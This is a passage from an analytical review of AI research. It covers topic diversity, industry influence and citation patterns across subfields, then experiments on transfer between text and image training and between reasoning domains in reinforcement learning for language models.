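The variety of AI research, as measured by balance and Rao–Stirling, rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The Weitzman measure rose more smoothly and mostly levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different topic model, a wider definition of AI and a sample with equal numbers of papers from each year. The results were broadly similar, though some versions showed a decline. The evidence for stagnation is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for a narrowing is much weaker.

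These measures also describe proportions, and the field was growing fast. About 60% of the AI papers in the dataset appeared after 2018. If a topic's share halves while the field grows fourfold, the number of papers on that topic doubles. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that relative measures may understate the range of ideas that a growing community explores.

The variety of topics increased after 2012, while deep learning was displacing other methods, as researchers applied deep learning to more and more problems. A field can therefore work on more topics while using fewer methods, and an index of topics would mostly miss the decline in methods.

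### Companies' share and influence

Companies accounted for about 10% of participations in AI research, roughly ten times their share in the rest of arXiv. A participation is one institution's presence on one paper, so a paper by Google and three universities counts once for companies and three times for universities. Companies' share of papers was higher, with the 15 most active companies contributing to about a quarter of AI papers between 2015 and 2019. That fell to nearly a fifth in early 2020 because the total number of papers was growing faster than these companies' output.

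Klinger and colleagues compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors, all from after 2015. The company papers were less varied on every measure. They dealt more with language, vision, recommendation systems, advertising and computer hardware, while the other papers dealt more with health, law and ethics.

It is less clear that a typical company is narrower than a typical university. A regression on 188 organisations, adjusted for how much each published, linked being a company to lower variety in 15 of 18 versions. But in 13 of the 18, the estimated effect was less than twice its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft.

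Papers with company authors also received more citations, averaging 26.5 against 13.6 for other papers. They still received about twice as many after adjustment for topic, year and team size. Klinger and colleagues suspect that companies steer the field through these highly cited papers and through their many joint papers with leading universities. Their data can't confirm this, since company papers may attract citations by reporting better results or coming with usable code.

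*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study of 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, shows that industry's share also varies between subfields. At conferences on the web and information retrieval, 40–60% of papers had at least one industry author. The figure was around 25% at general AI conferences, and at machine-learning conferences it fell to 11% in 2020–2024. Li and colleagues suggest that companies moved their machine-learning research in-house. But their count includes papers written entirely by company staff, so moving research in-house would lower the figure only if companies also published less. The fall could also be due to missing records of authors' employers, because measured international collaboration in machine learning, which depends on the same records, fell sharply at the same time.

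### Concentration around language models

The arXiv data end more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers the later period, using keywords extracted from 80,814 papers at five major conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a language-model keyword, under 4% of that year's total. The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025, when it was 19% of the year's total.

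The number of papers without a language-model keyword rose from about 8,400 in 2022 to about 16,100 in 2025. Reinforcement learning papers increased from 138 in 2017 to 1,202 in 2025 and made up about 6% of the total in both years, though some of the recent ones use reinforcement learning to train language models.

The shift was strongest at ACL, the main language conference, where the five largest topics made up a growing share of papers. Machine translation peaked there at 64 papers in 2019 and has been flat since 2022. Some of this may be relabelling, since an author who translates with a large language model can choose either "machine translation" or "large language model" as a keyword. At the vision conference CVPR, papers on models that combine vision and language went from almost none in 2020 to about 70 in 2025, a record for any topic there but only about 2% of the conference's papers.

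Khanbayov and Kurban call this consolidation but don't calculate a diversity index. An index based on the sum of squared topic shares might not change much, because a topic with 19% of all papers adds only 0.19², or about 0.04, to that sum.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) compares the vocabulary of papers before and after language models arrived. Topic diversity hardly changed in physics and mathematics, while the study describes computer science as coalescing around areas such as deep learning and generative AI. The study also found that stock phrases can make a field look narrower than it is. Health and life sciences at first seemed to have narrowed sharply after 2022, but much of the effect disappeared when the analysis excluded 105 such phrases, because the papers had become more alike mainly in format rather than subject.

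### Citations between subfields

Topic counts don't show whether researchers in one subfield read the work of another. Li and colleagues looked at this by comparing the actual number of citations from subfield i to subfield j with the number expected if authors chose papers at random:

R = Cᵢⱼ / [(Nᵢ/N) × (Nⱼ/N) × C]

Cᵢⱼ is the number of citations from i to j, C is the total number of citations, Nᵢ and Nⱼ are the numbers of papers in the two subfields, and N is the number of papers in all subfields. If a quarter of all papers were about vision and citations were random, one citation in 16 would go from one vision paper to another. A ratio of 4 would mean that one citation in four does.

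Li and colleagues divided the 25 years into five equal periods and the conferences into five groups. The ratio for citations within the general AI group fell from 2.0 in the first period to 0.4 in the last. They conclude that the subfields came to rely less on their own work and more on work from outside.

The evidence for this is thin. The general AI group consists of two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, that publish work from every subfield. The most cited AAAI paper in the dataset is about a network for image recognition, and when such a paper cites CVPR, the method counts the citation as going to another subfield. In vision, which has its own conferences, the ratio rose from 4.1 to 6.2. Li and colleagues also used Shannon entropy, another measure of balance, and found that how evenly citations were spread across academic disciplines stayed largely unchanged.

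The paper also seems to have swapped two counts, listing 7,280 papers for three large language conferences and 23,025 for two web conferences. If the calculations used the swapped counts, the expected number of citations within each group would be wrong by a factor of about ten.

A second study, *How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026), found strong divisions between subfields in 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024. Its main dataset links papers partly by the similarity of their text, so the researchers checked the result against 138,049 real citations. In 2022–2024, papers in each community cited their own community 2.0 to 2.3 times as often as random choice would predict. Language papers cited vision papers at 0.06 times the random rate, and vision papers cited language papers at 0.11 times. The exception was that vision papers cited machine-learning papers at 1.12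 times the random rate.

Combined with the number of papers in each group, these ratios give the approximate destinations of the citations:

| Citing papers | To language | To machine learning | To vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Machine learning | 16% | 65% | 19% |
| Vision | 5% | 32% | 64% |

The 2% probably understates how much language research takes from vision. The only machine learning conference in the dataset is NeurIPS. The study omits ICLR and ICML, where the Vision Transformer and CLIP appeared, so it would miss every citation to two of the best-known papers linking vision and language.

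Sorting papers by conference also hides where ideas came from. The transformer was a translation system, but Vaswani and colleagues presented it at NeurIPS, so a citation to it in a language paper looks like borrowing from machine learning. The five most cited machine-learning papers in Li and colleagues' study include Faster R-CNN, which finds objects in pictures, so some of the citations between vision and machine learning are vision researchers citing vision research. Ideas from vision may also reach language researchers through general conferences, without either group citing the other's own conferences.

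### Language research and other disciplines

Over a longer period, language researchers came to cite their own field more. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 language-processing papers published up to 2022. The share of citations that went to other language-processing papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 20% in 2000 and 40% in 2020.

Wahle and colleagues sorted the cited papers into 23 academic fields and applied the same balance formula as in the three-topic example. The score for the fields that language papers cite fell by about 0.18, or 30%, between 1980 and 2020, while the average for all 23 fields rose by 0.08. Computer science's share of the citations rose from 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020, and linguistics' share fell the most.

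Self-citation rose partly because language processing had few papers of its own to cite in 1980 and then grew. By 2022, the proportion had only reached the average for other fields. The index also treats computer science as a single field, so if a language researcher stops citing linguists and starts citing vision papers, the score falls even though exchange between AI subfields has increased. The decline is therefore good evidence that language research moved away from linguistics, but weak evidence about its contact with the rest of AI. Muntakim and colleagues' figures for 2022–2024 are more relevant to that contact and suggest that direct contact with vision was still rare.

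### Wider citing and fewer methods

Li and colleagues' account of subfields opening up and the evidence of concentration around language models can both be true, because researchers may cite more widely when their methods converge. Suppose that vision researchers all use convolutional networks, language researchers all use recurrent ones, and each group cites its own experts. Ten years later, both groups use transformers and cite the same machine-learning papers. Citations across subfields have increased even though the number of methods has fallen from two to one.

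Some of Li and colleagues' results fit this account. The ratio for citations from vision to machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3, and the ratio for citations from language to machine learning rose from 0.6 to 1.1. Their map of papers by text similarity also shows the vision and language regions joining in recent years, even as vision papers cited each other more intensively.

A shared method helps ideas spread between subfields, since an improvement to transformers can help everyone who uses them. But it also leaves fewer distinct methods to borrow from and makes the lock-in that economists describe more likely. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to track methods separately from problems. Keywords don't separate them, since they include both methods, such as "language model", and problems, such as "translation".

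### From citations to capability

A citation is weak evidence that somebody used an idea. An author may cite a paper to give background, to criticise it or to compare results. *How Do We Engage with Other Disciplines?*, published in January 2026, tried to separate these purposes in 950 citations from papers that combine language processing with social science. It reported that authors more often drew on ideas and claims when they cited another discipline, and drew on work in their own discipline for methods. Citation counts alone do not capture this difference.

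Researchers also use many ideas without citing them. Nearly every language model contains residual connections, but someone who trains a model with standard software has little reason to cite the vision paper that introduced them. Citation counts may miss the most successful borrowed ideas most often, because those ideas have become part of the standard tools.

The databases also have gaps. Li and colleagues report that OpenAlex, the database they used, listed 6,466 citations for the transformer paper when Google Scholar listed 206,819. They argue that such undercounting hardly affects comparisons between subfields. That may be true for typical papers, but the transformer paper accounts for an unusually large share of the citations between subfields.

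Even a perfect record of influence between fields would not show whether variety leads to better AI. Wahle and colleagues come closest to testing this by asking whether highly cited language papers draw on more fields than others. Before 2000 they generally did. The difference disappeared in the following decade, and in the 2010s highly cited papers drew on fewer fields. This is a poor test of the value of breadth because highly cited papers are not always breakthroughs. A paper about a fashionable method can collect thousands of citations because many people are working on that method.

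Klinger and colleagues likewise assume that variety is valuable and leave measuring its value to future research. Topic counts and citation ratios don't measure what AI systems can do. Topic variety stagnated in the years when the first GPT models appeared, and the surge in language-model papers after 2022 coincided with rapid progress. Concentration may have sped up that progress, but researchers also move to topics that are already producing results, so the progress may have caused the concentration.

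## Experiments that train one model on text and images

Studies from 2025 and 2026 that trained the same network with and without images, or with and without text, found fairly consistently that training on text improves a model's performance on images much more than training on images improves its performance on text. In many of these comparisons, however, the model trained on both received considerably more training, so the benefits appear to require less extra training than they do.

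### How one network reads text, pictures and video

The Vision Transformer showed that a transformer can process pictures like words once software has turned them into a sequence of lists of numbers. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list for each one. For pictures, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, resize each one to 224 by 224 pixels and pass it through SigLIP 2, an existing vision network that learned from captioned pictures, as CLIP did. This produces a 16-by-16 grid of lists, so each picture takes up 256 places in the sequence. They sample video at one frame per second and treat each frame as a picture, so a ten-second clip takes up 2,560 places.

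When the network predicts a word, it can use only what came earlier in the sequence, but when it processes one part of a picture, it can use all the other parts, because a picture has no reading order.

The training task also differs between the two kinds of data. For text, the network predicts the next token. For pictures, the training software mixes in random noise and the network learns to remove it, which later allows it to generate pictures from pure noise. Training reduces a weighted sum of the two errors:

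L = L_text + 3 × L_image

Transfer and interference can arise because adjusting a shared weight to reduce one error may reduce or increase the other.

Most of these studies measure language ability by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average error per token. A perplexity of 13 means the network was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

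### What to hold constant

An experimenter who adds pictures to a model's training has to decide what to keep the same, and there are three main options:

- Keep the amount of text the same and add pictures. This shows whether pictures disturb what the model learns from the text, but the model with pictures gets more training.
- Keep the total computing the same, so that pictures take the place of some text. This shows whether pictures are worth their cost.
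- Keep both the same and replace the pictures with blanks in one of the models. This isolates what the content of the pictures contributes.

The usual estimate of training computation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens. Tong and colleagues' standard model uses 1.5 billion weights per token. Training it on 520 billion text tokens takes about 4.7 × 10²¹ operations, and adding 520 billion tokens of pictures and video doubles that to 9.4 × 10²¹. Even if both models do equally well on text, a developer who only cared about text could have used the extra computation to train on another 520 billion text tokens.

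### Adding pictures to a fixed amount of text

Tong and colleagues made this comparison. The model that also learned from video without captions did slightly better than the text-only model on ordinary web text and slightly worse on a less familiar collection of notes. Adding captioned web pictures instead of video gave the worst perplexity of the mixtures they tried, though the decline in performance was small. This is good evidence that a model can learn to handle pictures and video without losing much of its language ability, but it doesn't show whether training on them is a good use of computing.

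In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 71 million to 3 billion active weights. Each model learned from 250 billion text tokens and up to 75 billion multimodal tokens, which include both pictures and the accompanying text. The models read pictures but don't generate them, and they were trained only to predict text. With the same amount of text, average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same whether or not a model had seen pictures.

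They also published scores from different points in training, which makes it possible to compare the largest models after the same total number of tokens:

| Multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens | Average score after 250 billion text tokens | Average score after 250 billion tokens in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.77 | 44.77 |
| 10 | 45.50 | 44.48 |
| 20 | 45.21 | 44.09 |
| 30 | 46.03 | 44.42 |

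All three models trained on both text and images did better on language than the text-only model when they had seen the same amount of text, but slightly worse when they had seen the same total number of tokens, including image tokens. These differences are small compared with the fluctuations during training, when an average score could stay flat for 25 billion tokens and then rise by a full point over the next 25 billion.

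Wu and colleagues estimated more directly how much extra computing multimodal training requires, by fitting curves of text error against computing. To match a text-only model at predicting text, their models needed about 4.7% more total computing with 10 multimodal tokens per 100 text tokens, 9.8% more with 20, and 16.9% more with 30. If the multimodal data had taught the models nothing useful for text, the figures would have been 10%, 20% and 30%. The multimodal data therefore improved text prediction enough to offset about half of the computing it added.

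Adding images to the training data clearly improved results only on spatial problems posed entirely in words, such as finding a way through a maze from a written description. The smallest models gained little, and the larger ones gained more. The size of the gain is uncertain because the scores are noisy. The largest text-only model's score on the spatial benchmark fell from 40.3 to 36.0 during its last 25 billion training tokens, which made the models trained with images look better at the end of training.

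Tong and colleagues also compared models at a budget of 10²¹ operations. An ordinary network trained on both text and images reached a perplexity of 13.3, against 13.6 for a text-only one (lower is better). Among mixture-of-experts networks, which contain many alternative blocks of weights and use only a few for each token, the text-only model did better, with 12.0 against 12.3. The paper doesn't specify whether the budget covers all the training data or only the text, and its method would work either way. If it covers all the data, the mixed models roughly matched the text-only ones with much less text, so adding images took little extra computing. A budget that covers only text fits better with the penalty that Wu and colleagues measured.

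### Replacing the pictures with blanks

Multimodal data adds captions, longer training and pictures all at once. In October 2026, the same group separated these factors in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) by training pairs of models at six sizes. One model in each pair received the pictures, while the other received one meaningless token repeated in place of every piece of a picture. Both models trained on the same text in the same order, with the same sequence lengths and the same amount of computation.

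Replacing the pictures with blanks made almost no difference to how well the models predicted ordinary text. Text error was on average 0.006% lower with the blanks, and average scores on 15 language benchmarks were close. If the content of the pictures doesn't improve text prediction, the accompanying words probably account for the half of the computing recovered in the July result.

Spatial reasoning, by contrast, improved with training on pictures. On 15 text-only benchmarks, the largest model scored 44.25% when trained with pictures and 39.87% when trained with blank images. The gains were most consistent in locating objects, following routes and planning, and much less consistent in geometry and physical common sense. In Blocksworld, a puzzle that requires listing the moves to rearrange stacks of blocks, the model trained with pictures solved 27.6% of the problems and the other solved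 21.0%.

These are the best controlled results on how training on images affects language performance, and a gain of over four points from data unrelated to the test questions is impressive. However, the gain didn't grow steadily with model size. It was 3.6 points for the model with 128 million active weights, about 1.2 points for two larger ones, and 4.4 points for the largest, so extrapolating to commercial models would be risky.

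The blanks are also an unrealistically weak baseline, because no developer would fill a quarter of a training run with them. A developer might get similar gains by using the same computing to train on written directions, maps described in words and block puzzles. The experiment shows that pictures can teach a model something about space that carries over to text, but not that using pictures takes the least computing.

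### When pictures interfere with language

Tong and colleagues suspect that captions, not pictures, caused the small loss of language ability in their models. Captions are shorter and more repetitive than ordinary web pages, so a model trained on billions of them learns a different style of text. The researchers measured how much three collections of captions differed from their main text and found that the more different ones generally did more harm. Three collections is a very small sample, but the explanation is consistent with the October experiment, where removing the pictures and keeping the captions changed almost nothing.

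Captions can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford trained models on 50 billion text tokens and 50 billion image tokens, mostly without captions, and varied the type of image. Adding photographs raised perplexity by 0.075 relative to a model trained only on the text, and adding video raised it by 0.052. Adding single-colour rectangles lowered it by 0.211, and adding random noise lowered it by 0.183.

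The researchers conclude that simple visual tasks help language, while complex ones compete with it for the network's capacity. The competition is plausible, particularly since these models had to generate pictures, whereas those of Wu and colleagues only had to read them. The benefit from simple tasks is strange, because a blue rectangle contains nothing that could help a model understand a sentence. Longer processing doesn't explain it either, since the results stayed close to those of a model trained on one kind of data when the researchers fed in the other kind but gave it no weight in training. The easy task may have made the training process run better. A small fall in perplexity, such as the one that Tong and colleagues found with video, is therefore not necessarily a sign that a model has learned about the world by seeing it.

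The design of the network can turn interference into transfer. Using the simplest text and pictures, the Meta and Oxford researchers changed which parts of the transformer the two kinds of data shared:

| Network design | Change in language perplexity | Change in image error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything shared | +0.272 | +0.0537 |
| Separate feed-forward layers | −0.211 | −0.0168 |
| Separate feed-forward layers and attention | −0.045 | −0.0064 |

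Feed-forward layers, unlike attention, process each token by itself. Giving text and pictures their own feed-forward layers apparently stops them from competing for the same weights, while shared attention still lets one benefit from the other. When the researchers separated everything, the effects nearly vanished. Transfer between text and pictures therefore depends partly on the model's design. All these runs used the same random seed, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is due to chance.

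Interference can be severe if a developer adds pictures late and stops training on text. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a finished language model, Qwen3-1.7B, only on examples that combined images and text lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 23.5 points. A version trained on video before this fine-tuning lost 18.6 points. Factual knowledge and common sense barely suffered. Earlier developers reduced such losses by mixing ordinary text back in. The training schedule seems to be the main cause, since models trained on text and pictures together from the beginning showed no comparable interference.

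### What text gives vision

Text data affects a model's visual abilities more than visual data affects its language abilities. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* kept visual data at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion text tokens. Models trained on more text generated better pictures and answered questions about pictures better in every category, especially questions that required background knowledge or reading charts. But the model with the most text trained on five times as much data as the model with none, so this design can't show whether the text was worth the extra compute.

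A second experiment in the same paper fixes that problem. The researchers trained each model on one trillion tokens and changed only the mixture, splitting whatever was not text evenly between understanding pictures and generating them:

| Share of text | Language perplexity (lower is better) | Language accuracy | Accuracy on questions about pictures | Following image descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
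| 10% | 19.27 | 41.9 | 32.7 | 0.326 |
| 30% | 16.73 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 0.361 |
| 50% | 15.98 | 46.6 | 37.0 | 0.385 |
| 70% | 15.68 | 47.0 | 38.1 | 0.399 |
| 90% | 15.48 | 48.1 | 35.8 | 0.336 |

Raising the share of text from 10% to 70% cut the visual data by two thirds, yet the models became better at answering questions about pictures. This is the strongest evidence that text helps vision, because every model in the table was trained with the same total compute. Visual performance fell again at 90% text, so the models still needed a substantial number of pictures. Training on more pictures also reduced accuracy on language, by about 1.5 points when the share of pictures rose from 10% to 50%.

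Tong and colleagues found a similar effect with a fixed total of 100 billion training tokens. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of plain text, captioned pictures or video did better than a model trained on 100 billion tokens of such questions. Their experiments on predicting what a moving robot's camera will see next showed the same pattern, with video as the most useful supplement. In both cases, adding other kinds of data helped more than adding more data for the target task, although this may also be because more data from a narrow dataset adds little new information.

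Part of this advantage comes from the tests, since a model has to understand a question before it can answer it. Text may do less for picture quality. In *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image generators entirely on 100 million captioned pictures. With the training budget fixed, adding text-only data didn't improve the pictures. One of their models, with 1.6 billion weights, also beat a generator that relied on a pretrained language model, while using 275 times less total computing. They measured quality by how closely a large set of generated pictures resembled real ones, so the scores depend more on realism than on how well each picture matches a complicated request.

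The Meta and Oxford results fit this distinction, since language seems to help a model more with what to draw than with how to draw it. In a larger test with two trillion tokens, the team moved a fifth of the training data from image generation to text. The model followed descriptions better, but its pictures became very slightly less realistic.

The same paper offers some evidence on when to introduce visual data. Two models were trained on the same total number of tokens and the same amount of visual data, but one received none of the visual data during the first 60% of training. That model scored about one point lower on language and 0.8 points lower on questions about pictures. The difference is modest, but it gives a laboratory some reason to start training on visual data before its language model is finished.

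### How many words a picture is worth

In all these experiments, at least some pictures came with captions or questions that tied them to text. Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (2025), in *Better Together*, asked whether text can help even when nobody has matched it to particular pictures. They assume that pictures and text are two incomplete measurements of the same world. In their simplified mathematical model, the information about whatever the two have in common adds up:

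I(both) = I(pictures) + I(text)

Text and images together provide more information than either alone, so text can reduce uncertainty even when it isn't matched to any picture. Text can even help more than another picture if it supplies information that the pictures lack. For example, one sentence can convey that a mushroom smells of aniseed, which a thousand photographs may never reveal.

To test this, they trained image classifiers that shared their final layers with a text classifier. The text described the categories in general, not individual photographs. Across nine datasets, average accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.0% when they retrained the whole vision network. With only one labelled photograph per category, it rose from 45.5% to 51.4%. Unrelated data brought no improvement, so the benefit depended on meaning, not just on extra training.

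On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, Gupta and colleagues also found that an additional picture gave the same accuracy as about 228 words of text when the picture and text networks came from CLIP, which had already learned to match the two. The figure was about 1,034 words when the networks had been developed separately. After a few sentences, more text brought little or no benefit, so the rate isn't a general constant. It also counts only data, not the computing that went into the language model. The experiments cover only the classification of images and sounds, so they don't show whether pictures help with text.

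### Which comparisons match total computing

| Comparison | What stays the same | Total computing |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, adding pictures and video | 520 billion text tokens | About doubles |
| Tong and colleagues, questions about pictures | 100 billion tokens in total | Matched |
| Wu and colleagues, July | 250 billion text tokens | Rises by 10–30% |
| Wu and colleagues, October | Text and sequence length | Matched, but against blanks |
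| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, adding text | 50 billion visual tokens | Rises up to fivefold |
| *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, changing the mixture | One trillion tokens in total | Matched |
| Chandrasegaran and colleagues | Training budget | Matched |
| Gupta and colleagues | Labelled pictures | Rises |

The matched comparisons suggest that training on text greatly improves visual understanding. They show almost no overall effect of images on general language ability. Images did raise scores on spatial problems by a few points, but that gain might disappear in a fair comparison with training on more text.

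### What this means for vision research

A company has little reason to train on images if it only wants a better text model, but if it wants one system to handle both, it can combine them without giving up much. Much of the system's ability to answer questions about images will come from the text data. This supports OpenAI's choice to keep images in its main models while closing a separate video generator, at least if the aim is a general assistant.

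Training one model on both text and images may become harder as models grow. Tong and colleagues estimate that the ideal amount of visual data grows faster than the ideal amount of text. For ordinary networks, going from one billion weights to one trillion would multiply the ideal ratio of visual data to text by 51. Their exponents for mixture-of-experts networks imply a factor of only about 10. These figures are extrapolated from small models. None of the networks in these studies used more than a few billion weights per token, so the balance between transfer and interference could be different in the largest commercial systems.

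The weak effect of pictures on language is evidence against training breadth as a way to improve text models. It is little evidence against vision research, because the experiments depend on methods from that research. Extra text alone would not have shown Tong and colleagues which image encoder to use. When they replaced an older encoder with SigLIP 2, the score for following image descriptions rose from 0.47 to 0.57 with the same data and computing, and language perplexity improved slightly.

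Specialised encoders may matter less in future. Wu and colleagues did not use a pretrained encoder, and Tong and colleagues found that models working directly from pixels answered questions about pictures nearly as well as models with encoders. Even so, finding out when the simpler design is good enough requires researchers who train and test models on pictures.

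## Experiments on transfer between tasks in reinforcement learning and robotics

Reinforcement learning on one kind of problem often improves a language model's results on other kinds, especially in mathematics. Much of this improvement seems to come from knowledge the model gained in pretraining, or from learning to present its answers properly. In robotics, where there is little data for each type of robot, combining data from different robots has brought clearer gains.

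### How the experiments work

Reinforcement learning experiments can vary the kind of problem while keeping everything in text, whereas adding pictures to a text model changes both the subject matter and the type of data. Researchers train one copy of a model only on mathematics, for example, and test it on science and logic problems. They repeat this with the other domains and then train another copy on a mixture. A program usually checks the answers and assigns the rewards.

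Most of these studies use GRPO, the variant of PPO that does without a value function. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the training software compares each answer's reward with the group's:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right answers more probable. If all eight are wrong, every answer gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

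For two domains that share a model's weights, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, approximate how a small training step on domain i affects domain j:

change in error on domain j ≈ −η (gᵢ · gⱼ)

Here η is the size of the step, and gᵢ and gⱼ are the directions in which the errors on the two domains rise fastest. If these directions are similar, their product is positive and a step that helps domain i also helps domain j. If they point in opposite directions, the step causes interference. A training schedule that favoured domains with similar directions raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over one based only on how much the model was currently learning from each domain.

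### One experiment, step by step

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model from Alibaba. They collected 5,000 problems in each of four domains: mathematics, multiple-choice science, logic and puzzles. In the logic problems, the model has to work out which islanders always lie and which always tell the truth. The puzzles come in 36 types.

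For each problem, the model wrote eight answers and GRPO adjusted its weights. After 15 passes through one domain's problems, the researchers compared accuracy on all four domains with accuracy at the first training step. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Training domain | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
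| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic problems raised the mathematics score almost as much as training on mathematics problems did. But training on mathematics brought the logic score to only 30%, compared with 98% from training on logic. The researchers suspect that pretraining had included a lot of mathematics and little of the logic and puzzles.

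The science column reports scores on GPQA, a test with four options per question, so guessing should score about 25%. The untrained model scored only 8–11%, probably because it often failed to give an answer that the checking program could read. After training on mathematics it scored 19.6%, still worse than guessing, and that nine-point gain could have come entirely from more readable answers.

The mathematics scores also depend heavily on the test settings. The model trained on mathematics scored 66.3% in checks during training and 82.8% in the final evaluation. A 20-point gain from training on another domain is therefore less impressive than it looks, because changing the settings can shift scores by nearly as much.

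### Results from other studies

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found much the same asymmetry with larger Qwen models and six domains. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved readily when the model trained on other domains, while logic, tables and simulation (predicting what code will do without running it) mostly needed training data from their own domains. Even in mathematics and code, training on other domains helped mainly on easier tests and much less on competition problems.

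The division isn't fixed, however. In experiments by Yang, Liu and colleagues with smaller models, training on tables raised simulation accuracy by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 for training on mathematics. Mathematics was among the domains that helped the others least, although developers rely on it most in this kind of training.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a base Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics, and its average puzzle score rose from 9.07 to 24.08. About 70% of that rise came from one set of logic-grid puzzles, where the score went from 0.27 to 21.46. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions scored 31.50 on these puzzles without the mathematics training and 29.66 with it. Most of the apparent transfer was therefore probably the base model learning to answer in the required way. But the instruction-following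 version also improved on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, from 10.14 to 25.00, so some of the transfer may be real.

The same training lowered the average score on the two coding tests from 67.46 to 60.60. HumanEval rose from 70 to 82, while MBPP fell from 65 to 39. Both tests require short Python programs, so a loss of programming ability is unlikely to explain the MBPP drop. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none, and the trained model may have handled prompts with examples poorly. Training on CountDown, a game of reaching a target by combining given numbers, lowered the coding average more, to 29.59.

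Another test in *Can One Domain Help Others?* shows how much the prompt template can affect a model's score. A model trained on the liar puzzles scored 73.2 on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, when the questions used the same template as in training, but 1.8 when they used Qwen's usual template.

*Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 100 programs that generate new problems, so a model can't have memorised them. After a 3-billion-weight Qwen model practised games, its algebra score rose from 23.83 to 45.61, while its score on ARC puzzles fell from 6.49 to 4.26. In a separate test, training on other games raised its accuracy on a game it hadn't practised from 0% to only 3.3%. The model barely learned the games it practised, so its algebra gain probably came from a general habit, such as working through more steps, rather than a skill specific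 to those games.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game against themselves. The training contained no mathematics or science questions, yet a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average on eight reasoning benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 44.5. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model reached 39.7. Training collapsed when the opponent moved at random. A model facing a random opponent still practises writing out its reasoning and formatting its moves, so this is good evidence that learning the format alone didn't produce the gain.

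The results with other model families are much weaker. SPIRAL raised the score of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 2.0 points, and that of OctoThinker-8B, a Llama model with extra mathematics-heavy training, by 8.0. The comparison isn't clean because only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had been trained to follow instructions, but it fits the idea that the games draw on what a model has already learned. Stojanovski and colleagues found a similar gap when training on generated mathematics problems, which raised a Qwen model's score on the MATH benchmark by 9.7 points and that of a similarly sized Llama model by 1.1.

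### Order, mixtures and forgetting

Training on several domains one after another can damage what the model learned first. In *When Domains Interact*, a model trained on science alone scored 38.3% in the final evaluation. Adding mathematics training afterwards lowered this to 25.4%, but mathematics before science raised it to 40.8%. With three domains, the outcome varied even more:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
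|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each domain | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 70.0 |
| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

One mixed model did slightly better on average than three specialists. It was trained on three times as many problems as each specialist, but no more than the three combined. The combined total is the relevant comparison for a developer who wants one system for everything, and for that developer mixing looks like the better choice. Someone who only wants mathematics would do better with the mathematics specialist.

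The models that Cheng and colleagues trained on their full collection show a similar trade-off. Their mixed model with 32 billion weights averaged 54.2 over 17 benchmarks, while Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics-focused model built on the same base, averaged 47.5. Open-Reasoner-Zero scored much higher on AIME, a demanding mathematics competition (47.5 against 34.9), but it scored only 0.5 on logic-grid puzzles, compared with 45.2 for the mixed model.

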